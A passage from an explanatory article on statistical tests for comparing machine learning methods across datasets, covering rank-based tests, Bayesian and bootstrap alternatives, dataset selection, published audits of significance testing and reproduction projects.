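A method can also do better on the overall test than the significance marks on its individual cells suggest. In the 12 cells used earlier to explain corrections, the new method always led, and seven of its leads were significant without correction. For either metric, the signed-rank test over the six datasets gives p = 0.031 because the new method leads on all six. The result would be the same if none of the leads had been significant on its own. It would be a mistake to pool both metrics into a single test of 12 leads, because the two leads on each dataset come from the same runs.

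Demšar argues against counting only significant wins. In his extreme example, algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly, so the count is zero. Chance could explain any one of these wins but not all of them. *Fourier Analysis of Parametrized Interactive Quantum Classifiers* (2026) still counts this way. It tests its models separately on each dataset, using ten train/test splits as the sample, and then adds up the significant results. The top-ranked model has eight wins, no losses and 27 comparisons without a significant difference. Its balance of +8 would be the same whether those 27 differences mostly favoured it or its rivals.

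Demšar prefers the signed-rank test to the paired t-test for comparing two methods. A one-point gain may mean something different on a dataset where most methods reach 98% than on one where they reach 60%, so an average of the gains is hard to interpret. The signed-rank test uses only the order of the gains' sizes and is also less sensitive to outliers. If the gain on dataset 1 were 14 points instead of 4, the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.07 to 0.21, because the spread would grow more than the average. The signed-rank p-value would still be 0.094.

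With six datasets, as with six seeds, the signed-rank test can't give a significant result if the new method does worse than the baseline on even one of them. Even a t-test would need about 12 datasets for 80% power if the true average gain were 1.5 points and the gains varied as much as they do here.

### Ranking several methods at once

For more than two methods, Demšar recommends starting with the Friedman test, whose null hypothesis is that all the methods perform equally. On each dataset, the researchers rank the k methods from 1 (best) to k. If $R_j$ is the average rank of method j over N datasets, the test statistic is

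$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

It is zero when all the average ranks are equal and grows as they move apart. Because the usual approximation for its p-value is too conservative, Demšar favours a corrected version by Iman and Davenport:

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F}.$$

A significant result shows only that some methods differ. To find out which, researchers often use the Nemenyi test. It counts two methods as different if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

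$$\mathrm{CD} = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The factor $q_\alpha$ corrects for testing all pairs of methods and is 2.73 for five methods at the 5% level. Demšar also introduced the critical-difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by average rank and uses a bar to join those that do not differ significantly. A shared bar does not show that two methods perform equally well.

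In Demšar's example, the choice of follow-up test changes the result. The example compares the decision-tree program C4.5 with three versions in which one or both of two settings were tuned, on 14 datasets. The average ranks were 3.14 for the untuned program and 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96 for the tuned versions. The Friedman test was significant, but the Nemenyi test found no significant differences between the programs because its critical difference of 1.25 exceeded the largest gap in average rank. Testing only whether tuning improves on the untuned program requires three comparisons instead of six. A Bonferroni correction for three comparisons then finds one significant improvement, and Holm's method finds two.

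When all pairs matter, the Nemenyi test is a weak choice. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) compared five classifiers on 30 datasets. Nemenyi's test found significant differences in four of the ten pairs, and Holm's method in five. Two procedures that take into account which combinations of hypotheses are logically impossible found differences in six and eight. For example, if classifiers A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both.

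For the invented table, with five methods on six datasets, the critical difference is 2.49 ranks when all pairs are compared and 2.28 when only the new method is compared with the others. The largest possible difference between two average ranks is 4. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compared seven methods on six datasets, with a critical difference of 3.68, and acknowledges that this limited the number of pairs that could reach significance.

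Average ranks are especially poor at separating methods that rank close together. If the new method comes first and the same baseline second on every dataset, their average ranks differ by 1. With five methods, the critical difference is below 1 only when there are at least 32 datasets, even if the only comparisons are between the new method and each baseline. A signed-rank test between the two methods, with a Bonferroni correction for four baselines, is significant with eight or more datasets.

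### When a third method changes the verdict

The gap between two average ranks also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, made this objection to the Nemenyi test and similar procedures. In the following invented case, methods A and B each beat the other on ten of 20 datasets:

| Method | Rank on datasets 1–10 | Rank on datasets 11–20 | Average rank |
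|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The critical difference is 1.36, so the Nemenyi test finds A significantly better than B. Replacing C, D and E with three weak methods that always came last would give A and B the same average rank, 1.5, even though their scores had not changed. B lost by more places than it won by in the first comparison, but the number of places is a poor measure of the margin because it depends on how many other methods happened to score in between.

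The same thing happens with real data. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (Ismail Fawaz, 2024) gives an example with time series classifiers. Replacing ResNet with another classifier in the comparison reversed the order of two others, DrCIF and InceptionTime, and made the difference between them significant.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend a signed-rank test for each pair instead, with a correction for multiple tests. Its uncorrected p-value depends only on the two methods being compared. Sarigiannis, Parnell and Pozidis (2019) followed this advice in *Weighted Sampling for Combined Model Selection and Hyperparameter Tuning*, in a comparison over 67 datasets. The choice of test can affect a paper's main claim. *Soft Learning* (2026) compares its method with nine others on 37 datasets. The Nemenyi test showed no significant difference between the new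 method and four of the others: CatBoost, a tuned neural network, gradient boosting and random forests. One-sided signed-rank tests showed the new method to be significantly better (p ≤ 0.005) than all of these except CatBoost. These three results would remain significant after Holm's correction, even with two-sided tests.

Other methods can still affect whether a pairwise difference is significant, because the correction depends on the number of pairs and their p-values. Ismail Fawaz shows that a pair can gain or lose significance under Holm's method when the set of competitors changes, and proposes a matrix that describes each pair separately. This dependence matters less for a paper that compares one new method with baselines chosen in advance, since its claim already defines the family of tests.

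Another complaint about ranks is that they ignore margins. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, construct a case in which method A scores 95% against B's 50% on 20 datasets and 94% against B's 95% on 20 others. A and B have the same average rank, and *MARS* reports that the standard analysis cannot separate them. This problem mainly affects average ranks. A signed-rank test on the listed accuracies gives p ≈ 0.006, because each of A's wins is larger than each of B's. *MARS* proposes multiplying each rank by a weight based on the best and worst scores on that dataset. Adding a very poor method would change the weight of every method except the best on that dataset, so the remedy still has the problem that Benavoli and colleagues identified.

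Whether margins affect the ranking also depends on the data. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) ranked models on 101 datasets by average rank and by standardised scores, which preserve the margins. The two rankings had an average correlation of about 0.97.

### Four analyses of the same six gains

A p-value for the average gain is only one possible summary. The next table applies four analyses to the six gains from the example.

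| Analysis | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| t-interval over datasets | average gain on datasets of this kind | −0.2 to 3.2 points |
| Bayesian analysis | probability that this average gain exceeds one point | 76% |
| Stratified bootstrap | average gain on these six datasets | about 1.0 to 2.0 points |
| Replicability analysis | number of these datasets with a true gain | at least 3 |

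Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, which describes what the researchers consider plausible beforehand, to produce a probability distribution for the gain. Demšar later joined Benavoli, Corani and Zaffalon in recommending it over significance tests in the tutorial *Time for a change* (2016). They treat two classifiers as equivalent if their average accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, a range they call the region of practical equivalence, or rope. In their example, which assumes normally distributed gains and a flat prior, there is a 76% probability that the average gain exceeds one point, a 24% probability that it lies in the rope, and a less than 1% probability that the baseline is better by more than a point.

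The rope is the Bayesian counterpart of the margin in an equivalence test, and it needs to be fixed just as early. Without a rope, the Bayesian analysis adds little here, because the 96% probability of a positive average gain is one minus the one-sided p-value. A more practical figure is the probability of about 78% that the new method would lead on the next dataset of this kind after five runs per method.

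The multilevel models mentioned in the discussion of multiple comparisons use the individual runs as well as the averages. *Statistical Comparison of Classifiers Through Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling* (Corani et al., 2017) applies such a model to cross-validation results from many datasets at once and finds that it estimates the difference on each dataset more accurately than separate averages do. For the six gains, run noise accounts for 2 × 1²/5 = 0.4 of the observed variance of 2.66. The remaining 2.26 implies that true gains differ between datasets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, although with only six datasets, values from about 0.8 to 4 points are plausible. At the 1.5-point estimate, the model would move each gain only about 15% of the way towards the average, so −0.6 would become about −0.3. The method therefore seems to help some datasets much more than others, unlike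 in the earlier 12-cell example, where noise could explain all the variation.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed the stratified bootstrap for reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). It resamples the runs separately within each task and recalculates the overall score each time. For that score, they recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all run scores so that a few extreme games do not dominate. Because the tasks stay the same in every resample, the interval for the plain average in the example is only about a third as wide as the t-interval and clearly excludes zero. That interval is appropriate for a claim about a fixed benchmark, such as a particular set of Atari games, but far too narrow for a claim about other datasets.

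Dror, Baumer and colleagues take a different approach in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017). They estimate on how many datasets a method is truly better, while keeping the probability of overstating that number below 5%. The procedure sorts the one-sided p-values from the N datasets. To establish that at least u datasets have a true effect, it tests the null hypothesis that fewer than u do, with the p-value

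$$p^{u/N} = (N-u+1)\,p_{(u)},$$

where $p_{(u)}$ is the u-th smallest p-value. If fewer than u datasets have a true effect, at least N − u + 1 have none, and one of these must have a p-value of $p_{(u)}$ or less for the test to succeed. The formula is a Bonferroni correction for those datasets.

In the example, the one-sided p-values for the three largest gains are 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.011. The test gives 0.0007, 0.011 and 0.043 for u = 1, 2 and 3, but 0.29 for u = 4, so the group can claim a true gain on at least three datasets. The number this version gives always equals the number of datasets that pass Holm's correction. A second version combines the larger p-values with Fisher's method and can detect gains on more datasets, but it requires the datasets' tests to be independent. Both versions rely on the p-values from the individual datasets, so if those are too small, for instance because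 of a lucky hyperparameter search, the error carries over.

### More datasets or more runs?

A group with limited computing time has to choose between repeating runs and adding datasets. Suppose that the true gain varies between datasets with variance τ², and that each run's score has variance σ². With n runs per method, the observed gain on one dataset is

$$y_j = \mu + b_j + \bar e_{j,\text{new}} - \bar e_{j,\text{base}},$$

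where μ is the average gain on datasets of this kind, $b_j$ the deviation of dataset j from it, and the last two terms are the run noise in the two averages. These have a variance of σ²/n each. If the datasets are independent, averaging over N of them gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/n}{N}.$$

With τ = 1.5 and σ = 1, as in the example, the group could divide 60 runs between the two methods in several ways:

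| Datasets | Runs per method on each | Standard error of the average gain | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.8 |

Ten datasets with three runs each are more informative than six with five. Even unlimited runs on the original six would lower the standard error only to 0.61. With a total of R runs over N datasets, the variance is τ²/N + 4σ²/R. The second term doesn't depend on how the runs are divided, while the first shrinks as the number of datasets grows, so using as many datasets as possible is always best for estimating the average gain.

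Adding a dataset takes more work than adding a run, because someone has to prepare it and tune every method on it. Single runs also provide little information about any individual dataset. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of prediction from tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as patient records), normally used up to 60 train/test splits on each of 142 datasets. With only one split per dataset, the share of comparisons that each method won over the whole benchmark changed by less than one percentage point on average, but the shares on several individual datasets varied by more than 20 points. Authors who want to explain why a method fails on a certain dataset therefore still need repeated runs on it.

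### Tests on large benchmarks

Benchmarks for tabular data are now large enough for tests across datasets to have reasonable power. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues built *TabArena* (2025) from 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. They rank methods mainly by Elo, a chess rating that summarises pairwise wins and losses, and report bootstrap intervals. A method's Elo rating depends on its results against all the other methods, a weakness it shares with average ranks.

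*Beyond IID* extends *TabArena* and compares 11 models. It runs eight of them with default settings, with tuned settings, and as a tuned ensemble of several versions, which makes 27 methods in total. The Friedman test rejects equality with p < 10⁻²⁷³, which is unsurprising because the methods range from simple linear models to large pretrained networks. The pairwise signed-rank tests are more informative. After Holm's correction, 260 of the 351 pairs (74%) differ significantly. With 351 pairs, passing the first step of that correction requires at least 14 datasets, so no pair could pass with the six datasets in the invented table.

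Power depends on more than the number of datasets. On the 16 datasets that include text, 85 of the 351 pairs differ significantly. On 18 datasets where a model must predict for new groups, such as an unfamiliar hospital, only 18 pairs differ significantly. One likely reason is that the ranking of the methods varies more across these datasets.

Which method leads the full benchmark depends on how the results are summarized. RealMLP, a neural network, has the highest Elo as a tuned ensemble, at 1,283 against 1,224 for the pretrained model TabPFN-2.6. A gap of 59 points corresponds to winning about 58% of direct comparisons. TabPFN-2.6 comes closest to the best error on average, and another pretrained model, TabICLv2, has the most first places. Anyone claiming that a method is "the best across 142 datasets" therefore has to specify whether they mean frequent wins in direct comparisons, a small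 average gap to the best error, or the number of first places.

These tests also depend on how errors are scaled and how missing results are filled in. For its signed-rank tests, *Beyond IID* rescales the errors on each dataset so that the best of the 27 methods gets 0 and the worst gets 1. This makes different metrics comparable, but a third method can again affect the comparison between two others by changing the scale on some datasets. Ranking also requires a score for every method on every dataset, so *Beyond IID* gave two pretrained models the scores of a default random forest on the 22 largest datasets, where they did not run. On the 120 smaller datasets, where no scores were missing, the pretrained models caught up with traditional ones in several categories.

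### Are the datasets a fair sample?

All tests across datasets assume that the datasets are independent examples of the kind the claim is about. Similar datasets violate this assumption. If the six datasets in the invented table were three pairs of near-copies, they would provide little more information than three datasets. A test that treated six positive gains as independent would give p = 0.031, but three independent positive gains give p = 0.25. This matters in practice because public collections contain many copies. *Beyond IID* started from 1,128 datasets and kept 142. Most of the others were duplicates, did not represent a real application or did not come from a prediction task.

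Even a carefully chosen collection represents only certain kinds of data. In *Beyond IID*, TabICLv2 ranks first on tasks with random train/test splits, RealMLP on those where the test data come from a later period, and CatBoost, which uses decision trees, on tables with many distinct categories. The Friedman test is highly significant in each of these subsets, so a low p-value does not show that a ranking applies elsewhere. The study also compared 49 of *TabArena*'s datasets with 20 new ones that met similar selection criteria. Pretrained models dominated on the *TabArena* datasets, but RealMLP outperformed them on the new ones, which were often larger and had more columns. Similarly, research on robust training often uses Waterbirds and CelebA because ordinary training fails on their rare groups, so gains on such datasets are weak evidence about datasets without this problem.

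Selecting datasets after seeing the results is more harmful. Suppose a group compares a new method with an equally good baseline on ten datasets and reports the six with the largest gains. The new method has a 38% chance of beating the baseline on at least six of the ten, and the signed-rank test on the reported six then gives p = 0.031. If the group had chosen six datasets in advance, the new method would have beaten the baseline on all six only 1.6% of the time.

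In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Roque, Soares and colleagues measured how much the choice of datasets can affect which forecasting method appears best. They evaluated methods on a broad set of benchmarks, then looked for subsets that favoured each one. With only four datasets, which they describe as typical for published studies, 46% of the methods could appear to be the best and 77% could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. These figures do not measure how often researchers report datasets selectively.

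Selection can also happen without any intent to mislead. A group that develops its method on six datasets will keep ideas that work there and drop those that fail, so the final gains on these datasets partly reflect that choice. As with a variant chosen on the test set, repeating the runs with new seeds does not remove this bias. The group can avoid it by setting aside several datasets before development begins and testing the finished method on them once. Using an existing benchmark in full also prevents authors from picking favourable datasets, although a popular benchmark gradually shapes the methods developed on it.

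## How well are published claims of superiority supported?

Several groups of researchers have surveyed published papers to see how often, and how well, authors test claims of superiority. Demšar surveyed papers from 1999 to 2003 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and found 174 that compared at least two methods by a performance score. Depending on the year, between about a quarter and a half of these used some statistical procedure to compare the methods overall.

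Almost all the significance tests were t-tests between pairs of methods. Some authors tested a new method against each baseline, while others tested every method against every other. Only a few papers a year used Bonferroni's correction. Between 4% and 16% of the papers counted significant wins. These figures are approximate because some papers did not say clearly which test they used.

### How often do authors test their claims?

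Later audits cover single fields. *Statistical Inference* (2021) examined 111 papers that proposed new or improved algorithms at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems. Over half of the papers seemed to use no significance test, and many of those that claimed significance did not name the test.

Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, drew a random sample of 101 papers from an estimated 1,585 on predicting which parts of a program contain errors. About 45% used formal statistical inference, and because the sample was random, that figure holds for the whole field to within about ten points. The researchers also looked for nine kinds of problem, such as not testing a model on unseen data, and found 427 in total. Only one paper had none.

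The largest of these audits, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), examined 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, each read independently by two researchers. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method was better than earlier ones and printed the best score in bold, but only 13% of those on classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours) supported this with a significance test.

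SMOTE creates artificial examples of a rare class by interpolating between real ones, and many later papers propose variants. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) found that 52 of 71 empirical studies used a significance test and 27 corrected for multiple comparisons. Another 19 ran uncorrected pairwise tests against a median of six competitors. If the methods are equally good, six such tests have up to a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive.

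| Papers | Number | Share that used a test |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, 1999–2003 | 174 | 26–53%, depending on the year (any overall comparison) |
| Recommender systems | 111 | less than half |
| Software defect prediction, 2019–2023 | 101 | about 45% |
| Medical image classification, 2023 | 126 | 13% |
| Medical image segmentation, 2023 | 221 | 10% |
| SMOTE and related methods | 71 | 73% |

These figures differ too much between fields for any one of them to represent machine learning as a whole. They also depend on which papers were selected. Intharah and colleagues chose influential papers, with a median of 179 citations, and less prominent papers on SMOTE may well use fewer tests. They had AI agents extract the details under written rules, with checks on each step.

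### Estimating the probability of a false claim

Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated the probability that each paper's second-ranked method was really as good as its first. Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers gave enough information for this estimate.

When two classifiers A and B take the same test, each image belongs to one of four groups: both are right, only A is right, only B is right, or both are wrong. Only the images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. Suppose that A alone is right on $x_1$ of the n images and B alone on $x_2$. With a prior that treats all combinations of the four probabilities as equally plausible, the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of these two outcomes follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to one:

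$$(p_1,\ p_2,\ 1-p_1-p_2) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(x_1+1,\ x_2+1,\ n-x_1-x_2+2).$$

The probability of a false claim is the probability that $p_1 \le p_2$. A computer can estimate it by drawing many pairs $(p_1, p_2)$ from this distribution and calculating the fraction with $p_1 \le p_2$.

Papers report each method's accuracy but not the share of images that both methods classify correctly. If this share is c, then $x_1 = n(\hat p_A - c)$ and $x_2 = n(\hat p_B - c)$. Christodoulou and colleagues assumed c = 0.67, the median for five networks on 12 other medical tasks. The next table shows how much this assumption matters for a typical paper, with 500 test images and a one-point lead (85% against 84%).

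| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 80 images | 75 images | 34% |
| 80% | 25 images | 20 images | 23% |
| 83% | 10 images | 5 images | 11% |

The table starts at 69% because two classifiers with these accuracies must both be right on at least that share of images. When the assumed value was impossible, as 67% is here, Christodoulou and colleagues replaced it with the nearest possible one. At that limit, the two classifiers never misclassify the same image. This is unrealistic because some images are hard for any model, so the method probably overestimates the risk for accurate classifiers.

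They repeated the analysis with the lower and upper quartiles of agreement, 0.47 and 0.83, and reached the same conclusions. But when a paper's two accuracies average more than 91.5%, even 0.83 is below the possible range, so all three analyses give the same answer and the check cannot reveal an overestimate.

For segmentation, the calculation gives the same number as a one-sided paired t-test on the images' scores. The calculation requires the correlation between the two methods' scores, which Christodoulou and colleagues again took from other data, and the standard deviations, which they often had to estimate from the averages.

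The probability of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% and 25% of them, respectively. A paper with a 6% probability of a false claim counts towards the 86% just as one with 40% does, so the figure does not mean that 86% of the claims are false. With this prior, the probability is close to a one-sided p-value, so the main result is roughly that most of the leads would fail a one-sided test at the 5% level.

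The calculation also treats the test images as the only source of random variation, so it ignores doubts raised by seed variance, unequal tuning and repeated use of the test set. Showing a one-point gain in accuracy would take an estimated at least eight times the median test set, or about 4,000 images.

### Leads that depend on a few datasets

Oh (2026), in *Position*, asks a different question, which is whether the model with the best average score is also better in the ways that the phrase "state of the art" suggests. Oh compared the leading models on ten public leaderboards, usually the top 20, and calculated three measures for each pair of models:

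- The effect size is the average lead over all datasets divided by the standard deviation of the leads. It has to exceed 0.2.
- The win rate is the share of datasets on which the leader scores higher. It has to exceed 60%.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of datasets that someone would have to remove to erase the lead. It has to exceed 20%.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails at least one of these conditions. About 52% of the 1,702 pairs were fragile, with rates from 39% to 75% on individual leaderboards.

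For the six gains in the previous section (4.0, 2.5, 1.8, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6 points), the effect size is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92 and the win rate is 83%. The breakdown point is 67%, because erasing the lead requires removing the four largest gains. The new method comfortably meets all three conditions, although the signed-rank test gave p = 0.094. The measures describe how evenly a lead is spread over the datasets, and with only six datasets an even spread can easily be luck.

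Oh also ran signed-rank tests, and on some leaderboards the two approaches disagree strongly:

| Leaderboard | Datasets or subjects | Pairs with p < 0.05 | Pairs that met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 75% | 61% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 9% | 54% |
| TabArena Multiclass (tabular data) | 8 | 7% | 41% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error (forecasting) | 72 | 65% | 25% |

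Fixed thresholds are easier to pass by chance when there are few datasets. If one model's leads over the other are independent across datasets and normally distributed, two equally good models will differ by an effect size above 0.2 about 59% of the time with eight datasets, but only 14% of the time with 57. In forecasting, one dataset with huge squared errors can give one model the better average even though the other does better on almost all the others. The signed-rank test can then be significant in favour of the model with the worse average.

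The thresholds are open to dispute. For normally distributed leads, the first condition's win rate of 60% corresponds to an effect size of 0.25, and the third condition's breakdown point of 20% corresponds to one of 0.35. The third condition is therefore considerably stricter, and pairs failed it most often on eight of the ten leaderboards. Oh takes the 20% threshold from robust statistics, where it is a rule of thumb for judging estimators and does not establish how stable a lead between two models should be.

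Oh replies that the thresholds are lenient. For example, Bouthillier and colleagues set the threshold for the probability of outperforming at 75%, while Oh sets it at 60%. Varying one threshold at a time never brought the share of fragile pairs on HELM MMLU below 30%. Oh also writes that fragility rates stay above 50% even under the most lenient threshold tested, but this cannot be true of every leaderboard, since four of the ten are below 50% with the default thresholds.

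On HELM MMLU, the share of fragile pairs was about the same with 7 subjects as with 57, and Oh concludes that adding tasks does not solve the problem. That conclusion is right for these measures, because a lead that varies a lot between subjects will still vary a lot when more subjects are added. But more independent subjects would make the estimate of the *average* lead more precise.

### What happens when others repeat the experiments?

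A lead of 20 points may be real even if nobody tested its significance, and a faulty experiment can produce a significant lead, so counting tests does not show which claims are true. Intharah and colleagues sampled 300 applications of SMOTE at random and estimate that 37% of all applications create the artificial examples before setting aside the test data. Some artificial examples are then blends of test examples, so the training data contains information about the test data. This can raise the model's scores in every run, so a significance test across runs would not detect the problem.

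Repeating the experiments is a more direct check. JTT's large lead over ordinary training almost vanished when Idrissi and colleagues retrained both. New methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner in their own papers, but according to Intharah and colleagues, independent studies find that the gains shrink with strong classifiers and well-chosen decision thresholds. *What we know about machine learning's replication crisis* quotes a benchmark which found that performance differed about as much between optimizers as between runs of one optimizer with new seeds or new tuning.

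Winning a prize doesn't guarantee that a paper's claims are well supported either. One of ICML's outstanding papers of 2022 proposed training private models on a condensed version of the data. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track for refutations, describes how other researchers then used statistical tests to argue that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline. Such examples show that prominent claims can fail, but they are weak evidence of how many claims would fail if re-examined, because people tend to re-examine results they already doubt.

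In 2026, the company SAI had AI agents try to reproduce the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, fewer than 1% of submissions. According to 机器之心's Chinese news report *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 reproductions. In 34 of them the agents reproduced more than 40% of the paper's claims, and in 8 more than 80%. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Failures often had mundane causes such as missing files, broken software dependencies or models that had gone offline.

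A public challenge run by the company Hugging Face covered more papers in less depth. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 ICML papers. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers were fully reproducible. At least one claim was false or contested in 23% of the papers, and different teams got conflicting results for 242. An automated judge decided the outcomes. Participants earned two points for fully reproducing or fully refuting a claim and one for a small-scale reproduction (Hugging Face, 2026), so many results rest on reduced experiments.

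Both projects checked claims of every kind, not only those of superiority. Neither set of figures measures how often a method would keep its lead if it were retrained with new seeds. Rerunning the original code with the original seeds can reproduce a lucky result exactly, and a program's failure to run doesn't show whether the method was better.

### What do conferences ask of authors?

NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, has asked authors about error bars since 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes its first compulsory checklist, which included a question on whether the paper clearly defined its error bars. Papers that answered "yes" to many of the questions had higher acceptance rates, which gives authors a reason to answer "yes". Only 34% of reviewers said the answers had helped them judge a paper.

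The present checklist dates from 2021. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) traces how its question about error bars grew from one line into a paragraph of rules by 2024. Recent papers reprint the current version with their answers. In *Rollout Cards* (2026), the question is whether the paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars "or other appropriate information about the statistical significance of the experiments". Authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should explain how they calculated the error bars, which sources of variation the bars cover, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors.

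These rules would improve many tables, but they do not specify how many runs a comparison needs or how to handle 48 tests. The invented table of marks would qualify for a "yes" without any correction for multiple testing.

NeurIPS rejects papers that omit its checklist, but it accepts "no" as an answer. The instructions, reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), list the amount of computation required as an example of a proper justification for leaving out error bars. A "yes" does not always mean that a paper reports error bars. *Rollout Cards* answered "yes" for an analysis without them, reasonably, because it had regraded existing results by a fixed procedure with no randomness.

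There is little evidence on how accurate the answers are. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues note in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that hardly anyone verifies them. They had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers with their code. Of these, 87 had released code, but only 8 had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Researchers who checked 120 of the agent's findings judged 10% to be wrong or trivial. The audit concerns code rather than error bars, but it suggests that a conference can't rely on authors' descriptions of their work.

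Checks before publication can lead to corrections. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a conference that used an AI agent to examine 133 figures and tables from 36 papers. The organisers contacted authors about 20 issues in ten papers, and a second audit recommended closing 15 of the issues.

### Tests, intervals or more modest wording?

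Researchers disagree about what conferences should demand. Christodoulou and colleagues want authors to do proper statistical analysis, report variability and use larger test sets. Recht objects that no one has shown that the NeurIPS rules improve papers, and that the main advances of the past 15 years came from intuition rather than statistics. For a benchmark with 15 questions, Recht would just read the answers. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht supports only stronger norms for sharing code, data and models.

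Recht's argument is strongest when the question is whether a model can do something at all, since one solved problem may settle that. It is weaker when the claim is that one training algorithm beats another by a point, because nobody can tell from the answers whether a new seed would reverse the order. Recht accepts that it is useful to check whether a result is stable across runs, and calls the one-line question from 2021 "not the worst question in the world", so the dispute is mostly about the detailed rules that followed.

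*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reviews a similar, long-running argument among statisticians. It covers calls in 2019 to abandon statistical significance and a 2021 statement by an American Statistical Association task force, which defended p-values and tests as valid when researchers use them properly. The review also cites an analysis in which 94% to 98% of papers since 1998 contained at least one p-value of 0.05 or less. If nearly every paper has a significant result, requiring one will not separate strong claims from weak ones.

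Confidence intervals avoid dividing results into significant and non-significant, but authors often plot narrower error bars instead. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that when AI companies show error bars at all, these are usually standard errors. With five runs per method, two standard-error bars that just fail to overlap correspond to p ≈ 0.2, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to p ≈ 0.004, so intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. Readers are less likely to misjudge the result if the paper gives one interval for the difference between the methods.

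Oh proposes changing how authors word their claims. If a method has the best average but loses on many datasets, its author would write that it "ranks first on this benchmark" and report the win rate and effect size. Reviewers would check whether the wording fits the results. Oh compares this with medicine, where reporting standards made authors disclose how they had run their trials. Oh also argues that conferences have to act together, because authors who word their claims cautiously are at a disadvantage when others make bolder ones.

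Oh's proposal is the easiest to adopt because it requires no extra computation. But Oh's measures use only the published averages, so they cannot show whether a result depends on lucky random seeds. If retraining the methods would change their order, "ranks first" may be just as misleading as "state of the art". Oh concedes that readers may take "ranks first", too, as a claim of general superiority.

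Conferences can also make it easier to publish evidence against a claim. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines list negative results as a type of contribution, and NeurIPS has a track for reproducibility studies that the journal TMLR has already accepted.
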